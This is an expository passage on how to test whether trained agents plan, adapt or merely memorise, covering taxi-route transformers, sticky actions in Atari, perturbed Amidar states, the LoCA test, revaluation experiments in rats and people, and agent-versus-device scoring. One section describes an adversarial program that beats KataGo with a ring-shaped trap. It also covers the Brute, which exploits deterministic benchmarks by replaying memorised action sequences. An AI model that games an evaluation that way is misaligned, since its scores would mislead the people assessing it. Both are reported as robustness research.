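In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested how sequence models respond when a street is closed and they have to find a new route. They trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, to predict the next turn in taxi trips through Manhattan. Each training example was an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. The models never received a map of the 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

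One model learned from shortest paths, another from shortest paths computed with slightly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks. On new trips, all of them produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, meaning that every turn was legal and the route ended at the destination. The researchers then overrode a fraction of the turns. They replaced the model's choice either with a random legal turn or with the legal turn that the model ranked lowest, and made sure that a route to the destination always remained. The percentage of valid routes fell as follows:

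| Training data and replacement turn | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths, random turn | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest paths, lowest-ranked turn | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks, random turn | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |
| Random walks, lowest-ranked turn | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

The shortest-path trips average about 40 turns, so with 1% of turns forced, only about a third of the trips would contain a forced turn (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33). Since 31% of the routes failed, a single forced turn seems to have ruined most of the trips in which one occurred. This model had learned to produce the shortest possible route 97% of the time, but it could hardly ever repair a route after a forced turn. The random-walk model, which had seen many pointless turns in training, was far more robust.

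Vafa and colleagues blame an incoherent internal map. The street plan they reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained nonexistent flyovers and streets with impossible orientations. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) disagree in *World Modeling in Transformers*, which examines the same model's internal activity. They could read the taxi's current intersection from that activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they edited the activity to indicate a different intersection, the model usually chose its next turn as if the taxi were there.

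Beckmann and colleagues argue that the model's map is accurate but that the model sometimes loses track of where it is on the map. Forced turns tend to lead away from the destination, so repeated forcing creates trips that have already taken 60 moves and still have at least 20 to go. Only 0.1% of situations in training are like this, and the location signal weakens in them. When Beckmann and colleagues continuously strengthened the correct signal, success in their version of the hardest detour test rose from 63% to 72%. This supports their explanation, but more than a quarter of the trips still failed, so either the correction was incomplete or something else also goes wrong.

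They also found that the model chooses between legal turns using a "goal compass", a signal for the direction of the destination that favours turns leading that way. When they removed the signal, the model still made legal turns but struggled to reach distant destinations. Choosing a legal turn with the compass doesn't require comparing routes, so the random-walk model appears to handle frequent detours largely through a heuristic. The shortest-path models also have a goal compass, but they carry much less information about the taxi's location and almost never completed the hardest test.

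### Overriding actions

Researchers who test agents on Atari games adopted a milder way of overriding actions because the original games contain no randomness. Each game starts in the same state, and the same actions always lead to the same result, so an agent can score well by memorising a good sequence of actions and ignoring the screen.

To show how serious the flaw was, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested a program called the Brute. It records everything it has tried and repeats the best sequence of actions so far, with occasional random changes. It scored 1,432 in Space Invaders, about twice DQN's 673. In an earlier evaluation, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

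Their remedy was "sticky actions". At every time step, the game ignores the agent's new action a with probability ς and repeats the action it executed last:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

With the usual setting of ς = 0.25, a new action arrives a third of a time step late on average. Such delays barely affect an agent that watches the screen, but they soon put a memorised sequence out of step with the game. Even the eight-move sequence in the five-by-five maze would run exactly as planned only 13% of the time (0.75⁷, because the first move has no earlier move to repeat).

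The Brute's score in Space Invaders fell from 1,432 to 148, while DQN's stayed about the same, at 687. Results in the other four games were similar. In a wider test on 60 games, the two learning algorithms lost performance on only three. Sticky actions therefore expose one kind of agent without making the task much harder for the others, as a good perturbation should.

Random starts are an older safeguard. The experimenter either lets the game run for a random number of steps before the agent takes over, or starts the agent from a position in a person's game. Machado and colleagues note that the game is still deterministic after the start, so a program like the Brute still performs well. In Freeway, waiting at the start has no effect. Scores from different starts are also hard to compare, because an agent that takes over late in a game of Pong can no longer win 21 points.

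Replacing actions with random ones would also disrupt memorised sequences, but it can penalise good agents unfairly. In Q\*bert, a game played on a pyramid, an agent can lose a life through a single wrong jump near the edge. With sticky actions, which sometimes repeat the previous action, an agent near the edge can switch to doing nothing early enough that the dangerous action probably won't continue. Tests that add random errors to the actions of language-model agents also need to avoid penalising good agents unfairly.

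An agent that recovers when its actions are overridden is not replaying a fixed sequence, but recovery rules out little else. The direction table in the five-by-five maze recovers from any displacement because it stores a move for every cell, but it doesn't use the goal's location. Robustness to one disturbance also need not carry over to others. Blüml and colleagues trained their PPO agents with sticky actions at the usual 25% probability, and those agents still failed when the cars in Freeway stopped.

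### States the agent would not reach by itself

Repeating a few actions leaves an agent close to its usual path. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) moved agents further from that path. They used a rebuilt version of Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player earns points by covering the line segments of a board while avoiding five enemies.

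Their experiments distinguish three sets of states. On-policy states are those the agent reaches by following its own policy from the normal start. Off-policy states are those it could reach by acting differently. Unreachable states are valid positions that no policy can reach from the normal start, such as an otherwise untouched board with one segment already covered. Good play in off-policy states may reflect memory, since the agent could have visited them during training, but it could not have visited unreachable states.

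Witty and colleagues produced off-policy states by making the agent take 10 or 20 random actions mid-game, or by letting it take over from a person or another trained agent. They created unreachable states by covering one to four segments in advance, adding a segment, moving the player's starting point, or shifting or removing enemies. Each change to create an unreachable state alters one feature of the game, so a failure can be traced to that feature. Tracing a failure is harder when the agent takes over from a person, because many things differ from its usual situation at once.

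The fully trained agent, an improved version of DQN, did worst when some segments were already covered or the player started somewhere new. It mostly stood still and often ended the game without covering a single segment. In one example, covering one segment in advance cut its reward by roughly a factor of ten, even though this brought the level closer to completion. The network's estimates of future reward were about right in normal play but consistently too high in off-policy and unreachable states, so they did not reveal the agent's poor performance there.

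Agents trained directly on boards with covered segments earned 77% of the normal score, and agents trained with random starting points earned 90%, so these failures do not mean that the altered boards were too hard. The results show how brittle such agents can be, but they come from one game and one family of learning algorithms and may not be typical.

Witty and colleagues' most effective improvement was simply to have the agent take 50 random actions at the start of every training episode. This agent beat the standard one in every condition and earned almost twice as much from human starts and unreachable states. *Explore-Go* (2024) offers an explanation: an agent that has to handle more states well in training can rely less on coincidences that hold only along its usual path.

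This result also limits what we can infer from recovery about how an agent chooses its actions. The improved agent had the same kind of network as the standard one and still chose each action in a single pass, without searching through future states. Training had only widened the range of situations in which its stored responses worked, but an observer who saw it recover from an unfamiliar position could easily mistake this for planning.

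### Plotting recovery against disturbance

A single success rate is weak evidence of robustness, because almost any agent can recover from a small enough disturbance and will fail under a large enough one. A recovery curve plots how often the agent still reaches the goal against the size of the disturbance. That size can be the number of random actions, the distance the experimenter moves the agent, the depth of a barrier or, as in the taxi experiment, the share of forced turns.

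The earlier score, which places an agent between a null baseline and the best achievable result, can also measure recovery, but the experimenter has to remeasure the baseline and the best result at every size of disturbance. Witty and colleagues found that agents trained with a random starting point earned 90% of the normal score, while agents trained on boards with enemies missing earned only 14%. If these are the best achievable results and the null baseline is zero, a tested agent that earns 10% of the normal score in both conditions has a very poor recovery in the first (10/90, or 0.11) but a fairly good one in the second (10/14, or 0.71).

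An agent that starts further away needs longer to return, so if the time limit stays fixed, the curve will partly measure speed.

The ranking of two agents can also reverse as disturbance increases. Machado and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, who compared two versions of an evolved Atari player across 61 games. One version trained without randomness and memorised action sequences, while the other trained with random disturbances. The memorising version scored higher in undisturbed games but lower once even mild randomness was added, so testing only without disturbances would favour the more brittle agent.

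In the taxi experiment, the shortest-path and random-walk models perform almost the same with no detours but very differently at a 10% detour rate. The shortest-path model's performance collapses almost immediately, as expected if it cannot recover from any departure from the planned route. The random-walk model maintains its performance until about half the turns are forced, then declines. This pattern is consistent with an agent that can correct individual errors but fails when too many accumulate, which is also what Beckmann and colleagues found inside the network.

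### Searching for the worst disturbance

Each point on such a curve is usually an average over random disturbances, and an average can hide rare failures. Suppose an agent fails after one disturbance in 10,000. A test with 1,000 random disturbances will miss the problem about 90% of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). Missing it may be acceptable if the disturbances the agent faces in use are also random, but not if an opponent can choose them or the agent acts so often that rare situations are bound to arise.

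The taxi model gives a mild example. With 75% of turns replaced, the random-walk model completed 74% of its trips when the replacements were random but only 51% when they were the turns it ranked lowest. The second test still understates the worst case, because it picks each bad turn separately instead of searching for the most damaging combination.

A program that plays the board game Go can beat ordinary opponents reliably and still lose nearly every game to an opponent trained to exploit it. In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them, so each opposing move is a disturbance on the program's way to a win. Against ordinary opponents, the program KataGo plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won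 more than 97% of its games, even with KataGo running at superhuman strength.

The attacking program wins by setting a trap rather than by playing Go well. It lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Normal games rarely produce such positions, so KataGo's victories over strong opponents had not revealed the weakness. The attack also worked against other leading Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

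This weakness has proved difficult to fix. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: extra training on hand-built examples of the ring position, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood new attackers trained against the defended program, and most of the successful new attacks were again variants of the ring. A program that has only been shown to withstand known attacks may therefore have learned to recognise them without learning to judge rings correctly.

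The Go results also show that an agent can fail badly under a well-chosen disturbance and still be an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which is based on internal search. Before each move, KataGo searches through many possible continuations and uses a neural network to judge the resulting positions. If the network misjudges a ring of stones, looking further ahead helps only when the search reaches the point where the capture becomes obvious. Conversely, a purely reactive agent, which does no search, can pass every random test.

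## Changing what an outcome is worth or how it is reached

Tests that move a goal, block a route or force an action show whether an agent still reaches an outcome. Psychologists designed revaluation tests to infer from behaviour alone how an animal chooses its actions. The experimenter changes the value of an outcome, or what leads to it, and lets the animal learn about the change in one place. The experimenter then checks whether the animal behaves differently somewhere else, where it has had no chance to adjust by trial and error.

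### Rats and spoiled food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food regardless of what they did. They then gave one group an aversion to the earned food, and a control group an aversion to the free food, by pairing that food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. The rats could then press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced any food. The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group.

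The test had to withhold food because a rat could otherwise have learned during the test that pressing the lever now brings something unpleasant. Without food, the rat had to combine two things it had learned separately: that pressing produces this food, and that this food is now bad.

Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it depends on what the animal expects the action to produce and how much it currently values that result. A habit is a response that past rewards have strengthened, and it involves no such expectation. Nothing bad had ever followed a press, so a rat acting purely from habit would have pressed as often as before. General sickness cannot explain the difference between the groups, because both went through the same illness and later tests showed that their aversions were about equally strong.

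The same response can change from one kind to the other. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) reviews research which found that animals are sensitive to devaluation early in training but can become insensitive after extensive training. A test result therefore applies to an animal at a particular stage of training.

An animal may keep pressing a lever for devalued food because it has not learned that the food is worse, rather than from habit. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. They then made some rats ill soon after a single session with sugar water, and others only after a long delay. In the test, the first group performed the later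 action less than the second group did, but performed the earlier action just as much. In a second experiment, rats that tasted the sugar water again before the test also cut back on the earlier action. The earlier action was therefore sensitive to the outcome's value, but only after the rats had learned that value by tasting the sugar water again.

Balleine and colleagues attribute the drop in the later action to a Pavlovian process, a learned reaction to signs of the reward. This process does not require the rat to evaluate its action, so a drop in responding can have more than one cause.

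### Three ways of choosing an action

Reinforcement learning makes the contrast between habit and goal-directed action more precise and adds an intermediate case. An agent can store what it has learned about the future in three forms:

- Cached action values. For each state s and action a, the agent stores a single number Q(s, a), the return it expects after taking that action. It picks the action with the highest number and keeps no record of where the return comes from. Researchers call such methods model-free.
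- A successor representation. For each state and action, the agent stores how often it expects to visit every other state afterwards, counting later visits for less. It stores the reward of each state separately and combines the two when it has to choose.
- A model. The agent stores only the immediate result of each action. When it has to choose, it chains these single steps into possible futures and compares them. Researchers call this planning, or model-based control, and it is a form of internal search.

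*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* defines the successor representation as a table of expected future visits. With a separate entry for each action, it is

$$M(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}(s_{t+1}=s')\Big], \qquad Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'} M(s,a,s')\,r(s')$$

**1**(·) equals 1 if the agent is in state s′ at that step and 0 otherwise. The average is over trajectories that start with the agent taking action a in state s and then following its usual policy.

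Suppose an agent starts in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to a red room, which leads to a gold chest worth 10. The right door leads to a blue room, which leads to a silver chest worth 4. Without discounting, all three kinds of agent learn to value the left door at 10 and the right door at 4, so they go left.

In a reward revaluation, the experimenter swaps the contents of the chests, so that the gold one is worth 4 and the silver one 10. Each agent learns this by starting some runs in the red or the blue room, but never in the hall. Back in the hall, the agent with cached values still goes left, because its stored value for the left door has not changed. The agent with a successor representation still expects the left door to lead to the gold chest, but it now multiplies that expected visit by 4, so it goes right, as does the planner.

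In a transition revaluation, the experimenter starts again with the original maze, leaves the chests alone and swaps the passages, so the red room now leads to the silver chest and the blue room to the gold one. The agent again learns about the change only from inside the rooms. This time the successor representation fails, because its entry for the left door still predicts a visit to the gold chest. The planner combines "the left door leads to the red room" with "the red room leads to the silver chest" and goes right.

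| What the agent stores | After training | After reward revaluation | After transition revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached action values | left 10, right 4: goes left | left 10, right 4: goes left | left 10, right 4: goes left |
| Successor representation | left 10, right 4: goes left | left 4, right 10: goes right | left 10, right 4: goes left |
| Model | left 10, right 4: goes left | left 4, right 10: goes right | left 4, right 10: goes right |

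These predictions assume that the agent does nothing else between learning about the change and returning to the hall. Dyna, a family of learning algorithms, breaks this assumption because a Dyna agent uses its model to generate imaginary experience and updates its cached values from it. If the agent imagines going through the left door often enough, its cached value for the door will already be correct when it returns. It will then pass both tests without planning when it chooses.

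### Between habit and planning in people

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* notes that researchers have traditionally taken success at either kind of revaluation as a sign of planning. *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) used the difference between the two kinds to look for the intermediate strategy in people.

In the first experiment, 58 people watched two sequences of three images, each ending in a different reward, and said which opening image they preferred. They then watched the sequences from the second image onwards, after the experimenters had swapped either the rewards or the final images. When people rated the opening images again, their preferences shifted more if the rewards had been swapped than if the images had. Both shifts were larger than in a control condition where nothing had changed. People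 also took longer to answer after the images had been swapped.

One alternative explanation is that people planned throughout but found new rewards easier to learn than new sequences. A second experiment tested this with 88 people who chose their own route through the rooms of a castle. The researchers added a large reward that changed which action was best in one of the middle rooms, a change they call policy revaluation. If the alternative explanation were right, people would adjust as easily as after any other change of reward, because only a reward had changed. But people relying on a successor representation would fail to adjust, because it stores how often their old choices led to each place, and those choices rarely led to the newly valuable one.

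People adjusted about as poorly after policy revaluation as after transition revaluation. The odds that they switched to the better first move were about 2.2 times as high after reward revaluation as after transition revaluation, and 1.9 times as high as after policy revaluation. This is evidence against pure planning. But people switched more often in all three conditions than in the control condition, which a pure successor representation cannot explain. Momennejad and colleagues therefore fitted a model that combines the two, but noted that people might instead update their stored predictions by replaying memories.

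Later work has not settled how general this is. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025) write in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* that much behavioural and neural evidence supports successor representations in people and animals, but that nobody knows how these representations are acquired. *Adaptive integration of model-based and model-free strategies in human reinforcement learning* found that mixtures of cached values and planning explained people's choices in a maze task better than successor representations did.

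### The LoCA test

Unlike a rat, which keeps learning during the experiment, a trained network usually has fixed weights. It cannot learn that an outcome has lost its value unless the new value appears in its observations. For a language model, the tester can describe the change in the prompt. Another solution is to test the learning algorithm with learning switched on, as the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test does. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) based this test on experiments that neuroscientists use to detect planning in people and rodents.

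The environment has two end points, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. A one-way passage surrounds T1, so an agent that enters this zone cannot get out before the episode ends. The test has three phases:

1. The agent trains throughout the environment until its learning has converged. T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2, so it learns to go to T1 from almost everywhere.
2. The reward at T1 drops to 1. The agent now starts every episode inside the zone around T1, so it learns about the lower reward but gets no new experience of the rest of the environment.
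3. The agent trains throughout the environment again, with the new rewards. At regular intervals the experimenters pause its learning, start it about halfway between T1 and T2, and record how often it reaches T2 within a time limit.

An agent that worked out the consequences of the lower reward during phase 2 will head for T2 from the start of phase 3.

With these rewards, a small change affects which end point is best from almost every cell. The better end point always gives twice the reward of the other. With the discount factor of 0.97 that van Seijen and colleagues used in their grid, a reward keeps more than half its value after 22 extra steps (0.97²² ≈ 0.51). The grid is only 25 cells long, so going to the better end point is optimal from nearly every cell.

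The LoCA regret adds up the agent's failures during phase 3:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} (1 - f_i)\,\Delta_{\text{train}}$$

Here fᵢ is the fraction of episodes in the i-th evaluation that end at T2, and Δ is the number of training steps between evaluations. If an agent is evaluated every 1,000 steps and its values of fᵢ are 0, 0.5, 0.8 and then always 1, its regret is (1 + 0.5 + 0.2) × 1,000 = 1,700 steps. An agent that adapted fully in phase 2 has a regret of zero.

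The next table compares this measure with the same methods' regret when they learn the new task from scratch, in thousands of steps. The planners learn a model of the grid and use it to calculate the best moves.

| Method | Learning from scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (cached values) | 68.3 | 39.5 |
| Sarsa(λ) (cached values) | 30.1 | 14.9 |
| Planner | 7.3 | 0 |
| Planner with a tenth of the learning rate | 78.8 | 0 |
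| Planner that updates only the current state's value | 10.3 | 1.7 |

Speed of learning on a single task would be a misleading sign of planning. The planner with the low learning rate learns more slowly than Q-learning but has no LoCA regret. The last planner has an equally good model but uses it less thoroughly, so it does not fully adapt.

A successor representation would probably fail LoCA, even though only a reward changes. By the end of phase 1, the agent goes to T1 from almost everywhere, so its stored predictions contain hardly any visits to T2. The reward change is therefore similar to policy revaluation.

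### Planners that fail to adapt

MuZero uses a learned model to search possible futures before it acts. It did not adapt effectively when van Seijen and colleagues tested it on a version of Mountain Car, a simple driving task. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) think this is partly because MuZero relies on stored values, which it updates only for states it has visited. MuZero's failure, like KataGo's losses to its attacker, is compatible with internal search.

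Wan and colleagues also warn that the size of the regret is a poor measure of model-based learning, although zero regret shows that a method adapts and positive regret shows that it doesn't. In phase 3 the agent again gets experience from everywhere, which almost any algorithm can use to improve. How fast it improves depends partly on how it represents states and explores. The regret also depends on arbitrary settings such as the time limit, and in a random environment even the best policy sometimes reaches the wrong end point.

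The revised test therefore has only a yes-or-no result. It measures the agent's average return from starting points throughout the environment, during all phases. A method is adaptive if it gets close to the best possible return in phase 1 and again in phase 2, when it trains only around T1. If it never performs well in phase 1, the test is inconclusive.

Small differences between planners can determine whether they adapt. Wan and colleagues compared three planners that learned equally well in phase 1. The first, which predicted one step ahead and updated the values of randomly chosen states, adapted. The second had the same kind of model but updated only the value of the state it was in, so in phase 2 it never revised its values outside the zone. The third predicted two steps ahead, and its predictions assumed that it would keep behaving as it had in phase 1. The second and third planners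 failed to adapt and mostly wandered back and forth. Sarsa(λ), a cached-value method, did not adapt either, but it ranked above them on raw return because it kept going to T1 for the reward of 1.

Wan and colleagues found a further difficulty with neural networks when they tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn a model from images, on a simulated arm with two targets. Both methods store past experience in a replay buffer and train their models on samples from it. When the experimenters kept the buffer's old contents in phase 2, DreamerV2's model still overestimated the reward at T1. When they cleared the buffer, the model learned the new reward but forgot the rewards everywhere else. Neither method adapted in either case.

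*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) modified the replay buffer so that when a new experience arrives, it deletes old ones only from nearby states. This removes the outdated reward but keeps experiences from the rest of the environment. The change substantially improved adaptation in both PlaNet and DreamerV2. The original failures therefore came largely from how the methods managed stored experiences, and don't show that deep networks can't plan.

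Success is also ambiguous. PlaNet plans each time it acts, but DreamerV2 uses its model to train a policy network on imagined experience and then acts from that network without looking ahead. If DreamerV2 adapts in phase 2, the planning happened during training, and the policy that the experimenters freeze and evaluate is amortized, like controller D in the five-by-five maze.

### Habits that imitate planning

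The two-step task tests for planning across hundreds of successive choices instead of in one revaluation. On each trial, the subject chooses action A or B. Action A usually leads to state a and action B to state b, but each leads to the other state on a random 30% of trials. The subject then makes a second choice, which may be rewarded. The chances of reward drift slowly, so the subject has to keep learning.

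Rare transitions distinguish the strategies. Suppose the subject chooses A, a rare transition takes it to state b, and it gets a reward there. A subject with cached values has learned that A led to a reward, so it tends to choose A again. A planner has learned that state b is good, and since B usually leads there, it tends to switch to B. Planning therefore shows up as a tendency to repeat a rewarded choice after a common transition but switch after a rare one.

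Planning brings almost no benefit in this version of the task. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a planner earned rewards on 55.7% of trials and an agent with cached values on 55.8%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found that planning did not improve accuracy. Animals may not use a demanding strategy that earns them no extra reward, so Akam and colleagues studied a simpler version with clearer incentives. Rare transitions occur on 20% of trials, and there is no second choice. One state gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. In this version, the planner earned rewards on 64.9% of trials and the agent with cached values on 59.4%.

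The clearer incentives created a statistical artifact that made the agent with cached values show the sign of planning too. An agent that strongly prefers one action is more likely to have picked the better one, which produces more rewarded common transitions. The agent is also more likely to repeat that action, whatever has just happened. Akam and colleagues removed this false signal by adding a term to the analysis for whether the previous choice was correct.

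A harder problem is that an agent can learn a fixed rule that mimics a planner's choices. One such rule has only four entries: the agent chooses A after a reward in state a or no reward in state b, and B after a reward in state b or no reward in state a. If the agent chooses A, lands in state b by a rare transition and gets a reward, it switches to B, as a planner would. The agent doesn't need to represent where its actions lead, and it can learn the rule with cached values alone if it treats the last trial's result as part of the current state. Analyzing the effect of earlier trials distinguishes this agent from a planner, because its choice depends only on the most recent trial, while a planner's depends on several.

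Akam and colleagues' other imitator also passes that analysis. After every trial, it updates its estimate of which state is currently more likely to give a reward, then uses a fixed rule to choose an action from that estimate. If it starts at 50%, one reward in state a raises its estimated probability that a is the better state to 80%, and a second reward there raises it to about 94% (0.64/0.68, ignoring the small chance of a swap). Its choices look very similar to a planner's, and it gets about as many rewards. The researchers could tell the two apart by checking which model fitted the choices better, but they had simulated 100,000 trials per agent, whereas people in such experiments typically complete about 200.

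Akam and colleagues doubt that these rules explain most of the results in people, who have little practice and know the structure of the task in advance. They worry more about animals that practise for a long time. The concern applies especially to artificial agents, which usually practise for far longer than animals.

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) used a model-free algorithm to train a recurrent neural network, whose internal activity carries information from one step to the next, on many episodes of the two-step task. They then froze the weights and tested the network on new episodes, where its choices showed the sign of planning. Since the weights could not change, the network must have kept track of recent rewards in its activity. But a network that only estimates which state is currently better, and follows a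 fixed rule from there, would produce the same pattern. Model-free training can therefore produce behaviour that looks like planning, but the experiment does not establish whether the trained network plans.

One remedy is to change the transitions during the task. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* used a version in which common and rare transitions occasionally swap. A reward in state a then no longer indicates which action to choose next, so the four-entry rule fails, while a planner can relearn the transitions. An agent could still imitate planning with a fixed rule, but it would have to track both the better state and the current transitions, which gives four combinations instead of two. Akam and colleagues also suggest limiting practice or using neural recordings to identify the strategy.

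### Agents as systems that would adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agency using the same kind of change. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. They also derive an algorithm that uses data to find which parts of a system meet this definition. The definition does not require search, so a system can qualify regardless of the mechanism it uses to adapt.

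Whether a trained network qualifies depends on when the effects of its actions change. Suppose someone swaps the controls of the five-by-five maze so that "right" moves the agent left and "left" moves it right. If this happens before training, the training process will adapt by producing a different direction table (B) and a different amortized policy (D), each suited to the new controls.

If the rewiring happens after training, with everything fixed, neither of them adapts. Both choose "right" in the starting corner, bump into the left wall, and repeat this forever. The planner (E) does the same if it still assumes that "right" moves it right. It keeps searching for routes but never leaves the wall, so even a planner may not adapt after training in the way Kenton and colleagues' definition requires.

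In such cases, the definition may apply to the training process, or to the training process and the network together, instead of the trained network alone. A network can still qualify by itself if it adapts while its weights stay fixed. For example, a recurrent network trained on mazes with many different controls could learn to try a move and adjust its next moves based on the result. To test how a network with fixed weights will perform under changed conditions, a tester therefore has to make the change after training.

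## Scoring behaviour as agent or device

Another group of methods scores how well a supposed goal predicts an agent's recorded behaviour, without changing the agent's situation. These methods draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett contrasts this with the physical stance, which predicts behaviour from the system's construction and the laws of physics.

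*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the choice between describing a system as an agent and describing it as a device into a calculation. A device is described by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent by the goal it pursues. Any system can be described either way, so the calculation compares how well each description predicts what the system did. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

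### Weighing rules against goals

Let x be the inputs a system received and y the outputs it produced. The device hypothesis is a mixture of many possible rules d, each with a prior weight w_d. The agent hypothesis is a mixture of many possible goals u, each with a prior weight w_u:

$$M_{\text{dev}}(y\mid x)=\sum_d w_d\, d(y\mid x), \qquad M_{\text{agt}}(y\mid x)=\sum_u w_u \int_0^1 \pi_{u,\varepsilon}(y\mid x)\,d\varepsilon$$

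Here d(y | x) is the probability that rule d gives to the observed outputs. The policy π with subscripts u and ε belongs to an agent that makes a best move for goal u with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. The integral averages over all error rates, since the observer does not know how competent the agent is. Orseau and colleagues give the two hypotheses equal prior probability, so Bayes' rule reduces to

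$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_{\text{agt}}(y\mid x)}{M_{\text{agt}}(y\mid x)+M_{\text{dev}}(y\mid x)}$$

If there is only one best move at every step, the integral has a simple solution. For an agent with A possible actions that makes k best moves out of T, it equals

$$\frac{1}{T+1}\binom{T}{k}^{-1}\left(\frac{1}{A-1}\right)^{T-k}$$

An agent that makes the best move all eight times out of eight therefore gets a likelihood of 1/9.

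### A triangle among balloons

Orseau and colleagues tried this in a small gridworld with walls and four coloured balloons. They moved a triangle by hand and asked which hypothesis better predicted its moves. The agent hypothesis allowed four goals, one for each balloon. Under the device hypothesis, the triangle could react only to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move. That gives 24 possible situations with four available moves in each, so there are about 280 trillion deterministic rules, plus noisy versions of them.

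The table gives the negative log likelihood of each trajectory under each hypothesis, the natural logarithm of its probability with the sign reversed. The hypothesis with the lower number predicted the moves better.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
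| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight path to the magenta balloon, the unrounded difference is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85, so the agent hypothesis made the moves about 940 times as probable as the device hypothesis did (e^6.85). With equal priors, the probability that the triangle is an agent is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-6.85}}\approx 0.999$$

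The slow route to the blue balloon also counts as agent behaviour, because that balloon was hard to reach and few rules would have led there. The wall follower shows why the comparison needs both the agent and device hypotheses. A one-line rule predicts its moves far better than any of the four goals, although an observer might say that it wants to avoid walls.

The random trajectory gets an 8% probability of being an agent's, which shows only that the goals predicted its moves slightly worse than the device's rules did. Neither predicted them well. A policy that picks all four moves with equal probability would have a negative log likelihood of 138.6 (100 × ln 4), better than either hypothesis. The maximum entropy scoring that MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) developed in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* avoids this problem by comparing a goal's predictions directly with random choice.

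### Goals that change on the way

People often switch goals midway. In another of Orseau and colleagues' trajectories, the triangle heads for one balloon but turns towards a different one before reaching the first. No single balloon explains this path, so the agent hypothesis scored 92.1 against the device's 64.5.

They then let the agent change its goal. At step t, it keeps its current goal with probability t/(t + 1) and otherwise draws a new one. After each move, the weight of each goal becomes

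$$w_{t+1}(u)=\frac{t}{t+1}\,p_t(u)+\frac{1}{t+1}\,w_1(u)$$

where p_t(u) is the probability of goal u given the moves so far, and w₁(u) is its original weight. With this prior, the agent's score improved from 92.1 to 30.3, well ahead of the device's. The extra flexibility costs little when the agent never changes its goal. After 50 steps, it adds at most ln 51, or about 3.9, to the negative log likelihood.

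The triangle made the same moves in both calculations, but its classification changed from device to agent because the observer allowed for a new kind of agent.

### Five controllers with one score

The calculation uses only what the system did, so systems that behave identically get identical scores. The five controllers in the five-by-five maze all reach the green square with the same eight moves, alternating right and up. If reaching the square is the only goal considered and the walls leave just one shortest route, the agent hypothesis has a likelihood of 1/9.

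Suppose also that the devices choose each move only on the basis of the last one. Under Orseau and colleagues' formula for devices, the first move in any situation has a probability of 1/4. If the device repeats that move in the same situation, its probability rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7, as the mixture shifts towards rules that fit. The opening move contributes 1/4, the four upward moves 1/35 and the three later moves to the right 1/20, so the device likelihood is 1/2,800. The probability of an agent is

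$$\frac{1/9}{1/9+1/2800}\approx 0.997$$

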